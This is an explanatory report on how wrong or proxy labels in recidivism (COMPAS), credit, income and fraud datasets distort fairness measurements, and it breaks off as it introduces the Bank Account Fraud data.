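# Label errors in credit, fraud, income and recidivism data, and their effect on fairness

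## What a wrong label is, and how fairness between groups is measured

Banks, payment companies and courts use statistical models to predict whether a person will repay a loan, make a fraudulent payment or commit another offence. Such a model learns from a table of past cases. Each row describes one case, and one column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome. Some labels are wrong, which can make the model less accurate. Wrong labels can also be more common for one race, sex or age group than for another, and this can change how the model treats those groups relative to each other.

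### One record and its label

A dataset of home-equity credit lines on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, has one row for each customer who asked a bank for a credit line of $5,000 to $150,000 against the value of a home. The features are facts known at the time of the application, taken from the customer's credit report, such as how many months ago the first credit account began or how many accounts are in good order. The label is whether the customer repaid within two years. An invented example is a customer who opened a first account 144 months ago, has 20 accounts in good order, and repaid. A classifier is a rule, fitted to thousands of such rows, that predicts a new applicant's label from the features. It usually gives a probability of repayment first, and the lender approves applicants whose probability is above a cut-off it chooses.

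The label in each row depends on a definition. In a Federal Reserve analysis of mortgages, a loan was labelled delinquent if it fell 60 or more days behind at any time within two years of origination. Under that rule, a borrower who once fell 61 days behind and then paid every instalment has the same label as one who never paid again. A borrower who paid on time for two years and stopped in month 25 is not labelled delinquent.

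### Three ways for a label to fail

In the simplest case, a label is wrong because it differs from what happened, as when a borrower repaid but a clerk typed "defaulted". Researchers call such errors label noise. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) attributes them to insufficient information, mistakes by experts, disagreement between experts, and errors in encoding or communication. It cites estimates that around five percent of entries in real-world databases contain encoding errors.

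A label can also be an accurate record of something other than what the decision-maker cares about. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, separate the outcome of interest, which nobody observes directly, from the proxy that stands in for it in the data. Loan default stands in for creditworthiness, and re-arrest for reoffending. They recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. If typing errors were the only problem, perfect prediction of the corrected labels would resolve most concerns, but a model that perfectly predicted re-arrest could still be wrong about who reoffends.

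There may also be no outcome to record. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. OpenML, another data-sharing site, hosts a table of 5,960 home-equity loans covering only applicants the bank approved.

Deleting or changing suspicious labels directly fixes only typing errors. When an arrest stands in for an offence, every label can match the police file and still mislead, and when a bank rejected an applicant, there is no label to inspect. Not all research makes this distinction. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) treats past discrimination as noise that a correction method might remove. Even typing errors are hard to prove, because publishers usually strip identities from such tables before release, so nobody can trace a row to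 a person and check the bank's own records, according to *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024).

### Noise rates

With two possible outcomes, one gets the code 1 and the name "positive class", and the other gets 0. Let repayment be positive for now. Two noise rates then describe the errors, in the notation of Northcutt, Wu and Chuang (2017), in *Learning with Confident Examples*:

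- ρ₁ = P(recorded 0 | true 1), the share of true positives recorded as negative;
- ρ₀ = P(recorded 1 | true 0), the share of true negatives recorded as positive.

In a hypothetical group of 100 borrowers, 40 repaid and 60 defaulted, but the bank's file lists 10 of the repayers as defaulters and 3 of the defaulters as repayers. The noise rates are then ρ₁ = 10/40, or 25%, for repayers and ρ₀ = 3/60, or 5%, for defaulters. An auditor who starts from the recorded labels gets different rates, because the file shows 67 defaults, of which 10 are wrong (15%), and 33 repayments, of which 3 are wrong (9%). Northcutt and colleagues use separate symbols for these inverted rates and the noise rates, which are easy to confuse in a statement such as "15% of labels are wrong". The errors also lower the base rate, the share of the group in the positive class (here, repayers), from 40% to 33%.

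Northcutt and colleagues require ρ₁ and ρ₀ to add up to less than 1. If the sum were 1, a repayer and a defaulter would be equally likely to be recorded as "repaid", so the label would carry no information about who repaid.

### Four patterns of noise

Random noise is equally likely to affect any record. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) gives the example of a clerk who enters credit-line outcomes by hand and occasionally hits the wrong key, regardless of who the customer is.

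Class-dependent noise affects one true outcome more often than the other, so ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ. Jackson and colleagues give a hypothetical example of food-stamp data in which strict recertification rules cause more recipients to be recorded as non-recipients than the reverse. Feature-dependent noise varies with other facts in the row. For example, ten-year-old loan records that staff typed in by hand may contain more errors than recent ones from an automated system. Frénay and Kabán use this last pattern to describe errors concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where either label is plausible. Their names for the patterns can be confusing because they call class-dependent noise "at random" and reserve "completely at random" for errors like the clerk's slips.

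Group-dependent noise is label error whose rate differs between groups of people. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give each group two noise rates, one for each true outcome, and illustrate with a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women. They assume that everyone in a group with the same true outcome is equally likely to be mislabeled. This is a simplification, since a woman with textbook symptoms is presumably less likely to be mislabeled than one without them.

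Studies often use narrower versions of group-dependent noise. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) defines label bias as the share of positives in the disadvantaged group whose label flips to negative, and leaves all other labels unchanged. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also simulate errors that favour one group and harm the other, as when a biased selection process accepts more men and rejects more women.

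A bank that knows only its overall label error rate can miss a much higher rate within one group. Jackson and colleagues flipped labels at a rate of 30% in one subgroup of each of their 15 tables and left all other labels unchanged. The subgroups made up between a fifth and a third of the rows, so the error rate across a whole table was only about 7%, ranging from 5.7% to just under 10%.

### Four measures of fairness, from one table

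Suppose that 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for a loan, and that we know whether each of them would repay, including those the bank refuses. No real bank has this information. Repayment is the positive class, and approval is a positive prediction.

| | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Refused | 12 | 28 | 16 | 54 |
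| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The base rate is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. Each fairness measure compares the groups on certain cells.

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants approved | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% | 30 points |
| Equal opportunity | Share of repayers approved (true positive rate) | 48/60 = 80% | 24/40 = 60% | 20 points |
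| Equalized odds | The true positive rate, and the share of defaulters approved (false positive rate) | 80%; 12/40 = 30% | 60%; 6/60 = 10% | 20 points; 20 points |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay (precision) | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% | 0 |

By predictive parity this lender is perfectly fair. By the other measures it is some way off.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity to address two flaws in demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, provided the approval rates matched. Second, demographic parity can rule out perfectly accurate decisions. A lender that approved exactly the 60 repayers in A and the 40 in B would satisfy both new measures but show a 20-point gap in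 approval rates. This argument is good as long as the labels are right. Demographic parity is the only one of the four measures that a lender can compute without the labels.

Guha and colleagues chose predictive parity and equal opportunity for their experiments because the two reflect opposing interests. The bank wants high precision, so that the people it approves repay their loans, while customers want a high true positive rate, so that they aren't refused loans they would have repaid.

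Suppose the bank lowers its cut-off for group B, so that it approves 32 of the 40 repayers and 18 of the 60 defaulters. The true positive rate in B rises to 80% and the false positive rate to 30%, the same as in A, so the gaps in equal opportunity and equalized odds disappear. The approval rate in B rises to 50%, which cuts the demographic parity gap from 30 points to 10. But only 32 of the 50 approved applicants in B repay, or 64%, so the predictive parity gap widens from 0 to 16 points. The lower cut-off gives loans to 20 more people in B, of whom 8 repay and 12 default. The 12 defaults cost the bank money, and those loans may not help the borrowers either.

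Better arithmetic would not have saved the bank from this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the quantities are tied together. With p for the base rate, PPV for precision, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group, the false positive rate must be 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 30%, in group A and 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 13%, in group B. As long as the base rates differ and the model makes some false approvals, the groups must differ on at least one of these three measures. The base rate p is calculated from the labels, so deleting or changing labels may alter p and therefore the measured gaps between groups.

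### Which outcome is "positive"?

So far, "positive" has meant repayment, but in many studies it means default. Hardt and colleagues use the code 1 for the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting, and Guha and colleagues always make the desirable outcome the positive class in their experiments. The target column in the OpenML loan table, by contrast, is named BAD. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues pick the positive class arbitrarily when they use general-purpose datasets.

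The sharpest conflict in coding concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. Chouldechova codes reoffending as 1 and reports base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Ceccon and colleagues code *not* reoffending as positive and report 48% and 61%. The figures nearly agree once the coding is reversed (the small mismatch presumably comes from how each study prepared the data), but a reader who missed the switch would think the studies disagreed about which group reoffends more. The switch also swaps the noise rates. For Ceccon and colleagues, a flipped positive is a person who did not reoffend but is recorded as a reoffender. In Chouldechova's coding, that error would belong to ρ₀.

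Recoding the first loan table, with default as the positive class and refusal as the positive prediction, shows what happens to the gaps.

| Measure | Repayment is positive | Default is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 60% against 30%: people in B get fewer loans | 40% against 70%: people in B get more refusals, which is the same fact |
| Equal opportunity | 80% against 60%: repayers in B more often miss out on a loan they would have repaid | 70% against 90%: defaulters in A more often slip through |
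| Equalized odds | Both error gaps count | The same two gaps, with their names exchanged |
| Predictive parity | 80% against 80%: an approval is equally reliable in both groups | 70% against 77%: a refusal is more often a mistake in A |

The equal opportunity gap is 20 points in both columns, a coincidence of the round numbers used here. In one column the gap reflects harm to creditworthy people in B, and in the other it reflects leniency towards defaulters in A. Predictive parity holds in only one of the columns, although the decisions are the same in both.

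Even when the positive class is clearly stated, whether a positive prediction hurts someone depends on what happens to them afterwards. Chouldechova notes that a "high risk" score can bring a harsher penalty in one setting and, in another, a place in a programme meant to reduce the risk, which the person may well regard as a benefit.

A lender or court that suspects some of its labels are wrong commonly either filters the data, deleting the suspected records before training, or relabels it, keeping those records but changing their labels. Both methods change what a model learns about everyone who resembles the people in those records, so correcting one borrower's record can lead the lender to refuse another borrower. The question is whether each method helps or harms the bank, the repayers it would have refused and the defaulters it would have approved, and in which groups.

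## Recidivism data: how an arrest becomes a label

Much of the research on fairness in prediction uses the same table of recidivism data. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, built it in 2016 to test whether COMPAS scores were biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Rearrest is the positive class in this section, so a label of 1 means police arrested the person again within two years.

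### How ProPublica built the table

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how its journalists assembled a file matching COMPAS scores with later arrests, which they had to do because no agency kept one.

1. The journalists used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used the score to decide whom to release until trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything from 5 up ("medium" or "high") as a prediction of reoffending.
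2. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, running to 1 April 2016, and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth.
3. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state, so that they could subtract the time a person spent locked up.
4. Nothing in the files linked a score to the case that had prompted it. ProPublica took the case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the score, and removed people who had no such case.
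5. A person got the label 1 if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count, and neither did later charges for crimes that predated the score.

ProPublica took the two-year window from a guide by Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS. According to that guide, the score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense" within two years, but the label in the table records an arrest.

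The matching sometimes paired a defendant's score with the wrong criminal record because clerks had entered names or birth dates incorrectly. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found 15 errors, a rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. This rate counts bad matches, which don't always produce wrong labels. A defendant whose new arrest is filed under a misspelled name wrongly gets a 0, and one who is matched to a stranger's arrest wrongly gets a 1, but a defendant who wasn't rearrested keeps a correct 0 even if the search finds nothing. Fifteen errors are too few to show whether bad matches were more common for one race.

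The finished table had 7,214 people. These are the counts for the two largest groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants whom police did not rearrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those rearrested, 28% of black and 48% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. Northpointe replied that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both races, since police rearrested 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who had one. Both assumed that the rearrest labels correctly recorded who had reoffended.

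### The uneven cutoff

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the number of people in the table by the week of their COMPAS screening. He reasoned that because the court records stopped on 1 April 2016, nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have had two full years of follow-up. The table contained 998 people screened after that date, all of whom police had rearrested.

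ProPublica kept people in its table if they had been observed for two years or were rearrested within two years. For example, it would keep a defendant who was screened in October 2014 and rearrested in January 2015, but drop one who was screened the same month and had no new arrest by April 2016, because 18 months of follow-up was too short. As a result, the table had 44% more rearrested people than it should have had.

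Barenstein deleted the 998 and recalculated the results.

| | ProPublica's table | Corrected table |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Rearrested within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| – black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| – white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Precision of a medium or high score | 61% | 52% |
| – black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| – white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, black defendants | 45% | 45% |
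| False positive rate, white defendants | 23% | 23% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rate depends only on people whom police did not rearrest, and the mistake did not affect them. The false negative rate (the share of rearrested people with a low score) hardly changed, because 62% of the wrongly kept people had a medium or high score, compared with 63% of the other rearrested people.

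The correction weakens Northpointe's defence a little more, because that defence rests on precision. In Barenstein's rounded figures, the gap in precision between the races grows from 4 percentage points to about 6, and nearly half of the people scored medium or high had no new arrest. Northpointe had used ProPublica's table for its reply without noticing the problem. The base rates of 51% and 39% that Chouldechova reported also match the uncorrected table.

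The 998 labels are correct, since police did rearrest those people within two years. ProPublica's error was in choosing which rows to keep. Deleting the 998 rows corrects the base rate, whereas changing their labels to 0 would make those labels false.

A researcher can avoid the cutoff by recording how long each person went without an arrest. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) defines recidivism as the time from release to rearrest. Barenstein used a similar method on ProPublica's fuller file of 10,331 people, which includes those followed for less than two years, and estimated that 34% were rearrested within two years.

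The corrected version still has smaller defects. ProPublica dropped the last 756 people on its list for no apparent reason, and Barenstein dropped them too, to keep the two tables comparable. The records also may not include arrests outside Florida, so someone who left the state and was arrested elsewhere may be labeled 0.

### A wrong score is not a wrong label

Each row of the table holds a COMPAS score, which Northpointe's software produced soon after the first arrest, and a label, which ProPublica worked out from court records of what happened later.

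In ProPublica's table, 805 black defendants had a medium or high score and no new arrest. If none of them reoffended, all 805 are prediction errors and none are label errors. If 100 of them reoffended without being arrested, the score was right about those 100, and their labels are wrong as records of reoffending. ProPublica's 45% therefore doesn't measure label noise, and label noise may make some correct predictions look like mistakes.

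Some papers on label noise confuse errors in risk scores with errors in labels. In their 2023 study of noise correction, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use "the label noise" for the probability that a defendant is misclassified as "high risk", and call it group-dependent because it varies with race. *Fair-OBNC*, a 2024 follow-up by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, gives COMPAS as an example of label noise for the same reason. The confusion is easy to make because in ordinary English "labeled" can also describe a score. ProPublica, for example, wrote that white reoffenders "were mistakenly labeled low risk", referring to their scores.

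In some systems, a bad prediction does become a bad label. *Fair-OBNC* points out that when a court detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended if released, and that organisations commonly fill such gaps by recording the decision as the outcome. If a court recorded every detained defendant as a reoffender, its mistakes would become labels in the next model's training data. ProPublica didn't label its data this way. The confusion has little effect on the experiments in the two papers, which add artificial errors to other data: general-purpose tables from OpenML in the first and a fraud dataset in the second. But the COMPAS scandal is therefore poor evidence of how common wrong labels are.

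### From an offence to an arrest

Even if every name matched and every cutoff was right, the label would still miss most crime. A new offence leads to a label of 1 only if someone reports it or an officer sees it, and the police then identify the offender and make an arrest. In 2019 people reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police, according to a national survey cited in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). Police also arrest some people who did nothing, and the label then wrongly records an offence.

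Missed offences matter for fairness if police miss them more often in one group. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) defines a group's enforcement rate as E = I/C, where C is the number of crimes that its members commit and I is the number that the police record. The enforcement ratio is the rate for black people divided by the rate for white people. A ratio above 1 means that the police record a larger share of crimes by black people than of crimes by white people. C is hard to estimate. For marijuana, researchers can use a survey that asks people about their own drug use, but there is no comparable survey for robbery.

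There is ample evidence that members of racial minorities run a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police go out looking for. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) mentions a possible solution, which is to train models only on arrests for violent offences, where police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. Some evidence also supported this approach. The racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes roughly matches the mix of offenders whom victims describe in surveys, and some criminologists concluded that these arrests were a nearly unbiased measure.

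### Arrests for violent crime

Fogliato and colleagues tested that conclusion on incident reports that police agencies in 16 US states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. These reports cover crimes known to the police, including those that led to no arrest. The researchers kept incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as black or white. This left about 3.5 million incidents, more than three quarters of them simple assaults. They then calculated the share that ended in an arrest.

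| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

In this table, white robbery offenders were almost twice as likely to be arrested as black robbery offenders, which will surprise readers who expect the police to arrest black offenders more readily.

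Geography explains much of the gap. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the areas produces a 15-point gap because so many of the black offenders were in Memphis, where arrests were less common for both groups. Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures. Some of the gap remains when offenders are compared within a single police agency, mostly in the same direction.

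The researchers also used a regression for each offence to estimate how the odds of arrest vary with the offender's race, holding fixed other factors such as the victim's age, the presence of a weapon and the size of the police force. The odds of arrest were about 27% higher for a white offender for robbery, but only 3% or 4% higher for assaults. For murder and rape, the difference was not statistically significant.

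They don't trust these numbers, though. If a regression has the right form, its estimates should stay about the same when it is refit to a different mix of incidents, but theirs changed. White offenders were typically more likely than black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but when the victim was black the difference shrank or reversed. These results cast doubt on earlier studies that used similar regressions and reported a single effect of race.

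Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for why police would make fewer arrests in places with more black offenders. Police may put less effort into less serious violent crimes when the victims are black, which would lower the arrest rate for black offenders because most violence is between people of the same race. Or residents who distrust the police, often after years of heavy policing, may be less willing to help them find a suspect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute.

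### Which way the label errs

With rearrest as the positive class, ρ₁ is the share of reoffenders whose label is 0. The table above gives ρ₁ for robbery, 64% for white and 81% for black offenders, only for people who commit exactly one robbery, which someone reports, and no other crime. A person who commits three has three chances of arrest. If the chances were independent, ρ₁ would fall to 0.64³, or 26%, for white and 0.81³, or 53%, for black offenders. But the most prolific offenders appear to be less likely to be caught for each crime, and we can't calculate ρ₁ properly from the FBI data because it has no identifiers that link one offender's crimes.

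So the noise probably differs by race, and its direction depends on the offence. The label likely misses a larger share of white reoffenders for drug crimes, and may miss a larger share of black reoffenders for robbery and assault. The second pattern is less certain because people are generally more likely to report crimes against black victims, which would bring more black offenders to police attention. The COMPAS label combines drug crimes, assaults and everything else that can lead to a jail booking, so its net error could favour either race.

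This uncertainty affects the legal argument in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), which disputes the common claim that making a risk tool fairer makes it less accurate and so endangers the public. The paper argues that the claim relies on accuracy at predicting rearrest, and that rearrest data magnify racial disparities. A fairer tool might predict rearrest less well but still predict reoffending just as well or better.

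The first part of this is hard to dispute, since accuracy on a faulty label is a poor measure of public safety whichever way the label errs. The second part holds only if the label exaggerates reoffending by black defendants in particular, which is plausible for drug offences. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also suggest that fairness tools could improve the prediction of violent crime, and for robbery and assault the arrest rates found by Fogliato and colleagues suggest the opposite bias. The available data can't settle the question because, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note, there are reliable figures on who gets arrested but none on who commits crimes.

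*Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a review by Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), observes that most research on bias effectively treats arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes how evaluators declare many rearrest tools objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction. But if police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, two people with the same record may have behaved quite differently, and this test can't detect the difference.

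### Objections to COMPAS as a benchmark

Computer scientists have used ProPublica's table for years as a standard test for new fairness methods. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, who include criminal justice researchers as well as computer scientists, argue in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that this practice should stop. Several of their objections concern the label.

ProPublica's main label records the wrong thing even for its official purpose, which is to inform pretrial decisions. American courts accept few reasons for detaining a person before trial, chiefly the risk of flight and of violent crime, but the label also counts misdemeanours. It covers two years, so it includes arrests made after the original case had closed, when pretrial release was no longer at issue. Selective labels are another problem. If judges detain one race more readily, the people with usable labels no longer resemble everyone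 who was scored. Bao and colleagues also list the unequal follow-up that Barenstein found as a form of bias in the outcome.

Their complaint about artificial noise applies most directly to research on label cleaning. Some studies assume that the recorded labels are true, corrupt some of them on purpose, and test how well a method handles the errors. With COMPAS, this adds artificial errors to an unknown number of real ones. If a cleaning method correctly changed a 0 to a 1 for a person who had reoffended undetected, the test would count the correction as a mistake.

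Bao and colleagues blame the habit partly on how computer scientists publish. Reviewers expect a new method to be tested on the same data as its predecessors, and researchers sometimes add an experiment in under a week to satisfy them, which leaves little time to learn what the columns mean. One member of the group had several times reviewed papers that treated a "high risk" prediction as the preferred outcome for the defendant because the data codes it as positive. The group recommends well-designed simulations for researchers who only need to test a method, and collaboration with criminal justice researchers for those who want to draw conclusions about courts.

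Better labels are hard to get. Agencies also record reconviction and reincarceration. Using these as labels would exclude some baseless arrests, but the labels would then also depend on the decisions of prosecutors and judges. Bao and colleagues mention asking people about their own reoffending, which can improve the count. But self-reports also contain errors, and policy still depends largely on official records, according to guidance from John Jay REC, a research centre in New York (*Recidivism*, 2026). *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) proposes the more modest option of keeping the arrest label and calculating how much a fairness result would change under different assumed amounts of error.

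Researchers still use the table, now often with a caveat. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the objections but reports COMPAS results because the earlier method it improves on was tested on that data. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses two-year rearrest to check whether recidivism models do more than pick out young defendants, but states explicitly that it does not advocate building predictive models on that label.

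## Credit, fraud and income data: how the labels go wrong

Adult, a table of American incomes, is the most popular dataset in research on fair prediction, followed by COMPAS, ProPublica's table. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles and found that 118 used Adult, 81 used COMPAS, and 35 used German Credit, a table of bank loans. The labels in Adult and German Credit don't involve arrests, but they also depend on choices and reports that can be wrong.

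### When does a late payment become a default?

As the Federal Reserve's rule for mortgages showed, whether a loan is labeled a default depends on how late a payment must be and on the outcome window, the period after the loan begins during which lateness counts.

Many lenders use the charge-off as their test of lateness. A bank charges off a debt when it stops counting it as money it expects to collect and records a loss. American regulators generally require this when an instalment loan is 120 days behind or a credit card balance is 180 days behind. The borrower still owes the money and sometimes pays it later.

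Suppose two borrowers with instalment loans miss the payment due at the end of month 10. One never pays again, and the other catches up in month 13. Their labels depend on the lender's rule.

| Rule for "default" | Never pays again | Catches up in month 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days behind within 12 months | Default | Default |
| Charged off within 12 months | No default | No default |
| Charged off within 24 months | Default | No default |

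The table contains no recording errors, but each borrower's label changes with the rule used to define default. The choice of rule could also affect groups differently. If people in one group more often have irregular wages, and so fall behind on payments and then catch up, a 60-day rule will record more defaults among them than a charge-off rule will.

Recent loans need care because they could still default before the observation window ends. A lender that kept recent loans only if they had already defaulted would repeat ProPublica's mistake of applying its cutoff unevenly.

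### Applicants without a label

No rule can label applicants whom the lender refused, because they had no loan to repay. The invented lender from the first section approved 60 of the 100 applicants in group A, of whom 48 repaid, and 30 of the 100 in group B, of whom 24 repaid. With repayment as the positive class, the base rate in the lender's file is 80% for both groups. The true base rates among all applicants were 60% for group A and 40% for group B, but the file doesn't show this difference because it has no outcomes for the applicants who were refused.

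An auditor can use this file to check predictive parity, which only concerns approved applicants, but not equal opportunity, because the file does not show that 12 of the people refused in A and 16 of those refused in B would have repaid.

Some lenders guess whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, which credit analysts call reject inference. The crudest guess is that all of them would have defaulted. In the example, this would mislabel 12 of the 60 repayers in A (20%) and 16 of the 40 in B (40%), so the label noise would depend on group. The lender's measured true positive rate would also be 100% in both groups, because every recorded repayer would be someone the lender approved.

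### German Credit

The German Credit table describes 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. It covers only applicants who got a loan, so it has the selective labels problem. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the table, lists 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. Bad loans were heavily oversampled, so the 30% is not the bank's default rate.

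The meaning of "bad" is a little uncertain. In the corrected release, it means that the borrower did not comply with the credit contract. Fabris and colleagues describe a good loan as one with every instalment paid on time, so a single late instalment would be enough for a bad label. Neither description specifies how many days late a payment must be or mentions a charge-off.

The table is notorious for a different set of errors, which Grömping documented in *South German Credit Data* (2019). The code table usually released with it gave the wrong meanings for some values. For example, it reversed the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. These errors can mislead anyone who tries to explain a model's predictions, though they don't change the predictions, which depend only on the codes.

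A second error is worse for research on fairness. One column combines sex and marital status. The old code table defined one of its values as a woman who was divorced, separated or married, but the bank also used that value for single men. Nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the data, yet Fabris and colleagues found studies that still compared men with women years after the correction. They consider such results "noisy at best". Guha and colleagues also derived sex from this column for their cleaning experiments, so their comparison of men and women in German Credit is unreliable. Their comparison by age doesn't have this problem.

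These errors are in the features. The corrected release changes what the columns mean but lists no mistakes in the label. The label could still be wrong, and checking it would require the bank's original files.

Software can flag labels that may be wrong, but it can't measure the error rate. Cleanlab, a program that looks for label errors, flags 173 of the 1,000 loans in its own tutorial. The labels record whether borrowers kept to their contracts, and a borrower who looked safe can still lose a job and stop paying, so a surprising label can be correct. The tutorial suggests that the "original annotators" may have missed something about the most suspicious cases, though it acknowledges that some flagged cases may be merely unusual or ambiguous and recommends checking them by hand. Anyone checking them would be working from the faulty descriptions, which list all five of the loans shown as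 most suspicious as belonging to foreign workers.

Guha and colleagues also used a larger table of borrowers from Kaggle, a data competition site, and found no verified labels for it either. The true label error rate in both credit tables is therefore unknown, as is any difference in that rate between groups.

### The life of a fraud label

In fraud data, the positive class is fraud, so a positive prediction usually leads a company to block a payment or refuse a customer. The label often starts as 0 and changes only if somebody complains. Here is how that might happen with one invented card payment.

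1. On 3 March, a thief uses a stolen card number to buy headphones for $240. The shop's fraud model gives the payment a low score and lets it through. The payment gets a provisional label of 0.
2. On 2 April, the cardholder reads her statement and tells her bank that she never bought any headphones. The bank refunds her and starts a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop through the card network. The chargeback carries a code for the reason, in this case that the cardholder did not authorise the payment.
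3. The shop can accept the loss or contest it with evidence, such as proof that it delivered the headphones to the cardholder's address. This may take several more weeks.
4. In May, the shop loses the dispute, and its fraud team changes the label to 1.

A model trained on 31 March would have had the payment labelled as honest in its training data. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) calls this problem label maturity. At Amazon, where Tittelfitz works on fraud prevention, evidence about how an account behaves can arrive days or weeks after someone opens it. A company could wait for its labels to settle before training, but it would then have to leave out the newest data, which are valuable because fraudsters keep changing their methods.

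If a cardholder never reads her statement, a fraudulent charge may stay labeled 0 (honest) for good. Some frauds have no victim to report them. Tittelfitz describes fraudsters who create many accounts to find out which details get past a model, then abandon most of them. Those accounts look fraudulent but are never used for anything that would justify closing them, so they stay labeled as honest. Fraudsters may also leave such accounts behind on purpose to corrupt the company's training data.

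Legitimate payments can also be labelled as fraud. A cardholder may dispute a payment because she forgot making it, because she doesn't recognise something her son bought with her card, or because she wants her money back. Merchants call this "friendly fraud", and unless the shop wins the dispute, the payment gets a label of 1. Customers also use chargebacks for goods that never arrived. The reason code should separate those cases from fraud, but a table that counts every chargeback as fraud will mislabel them too.

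According to Tittelfitz, undetected fraud is more common than legitimate activity labeled as fraud, because customers whose accounts are closed or payments blocked by mistake can appeal, and the company then corrects the label. This is convincing for closed accounts, but less so for card disputes. A cardholder who disputed a purchase she made herself has already been refunded and has no reason to correct the record. Only the shop has a reason to, and it may not contest a dispute over $240.

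A company can measure the errors in its own labels by asking experts to re-examine a sample of cases. Tittelfitz therefore assumes that the true fraud rate is known, but treats the public fraud datasets used in the same work as free of errors. There seem to be no public figures on how many fraud labels are wrong, or on whether errors are more common in one group of customers. They could be if, for instance, older cardholders check their accounts less often, so that more of the fraud against them goes unrecorded. The unrecorded fraud would also distort any estimate of a fraud model's error rate.

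### The Bank Account Fraud data

Most public fraud data contain no information about the people involved, so they are of little use for studying fairness. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative, the Bank Account Fraud data, published by Feedzai, a company that makes fraud detection software. The data cover online applications to open a bank account, not card payments. A fraudster applies with a stolen or invented identity, gets an account that comes with a credit card, spends up to the limit and disappears, leaving the bank with the loss.

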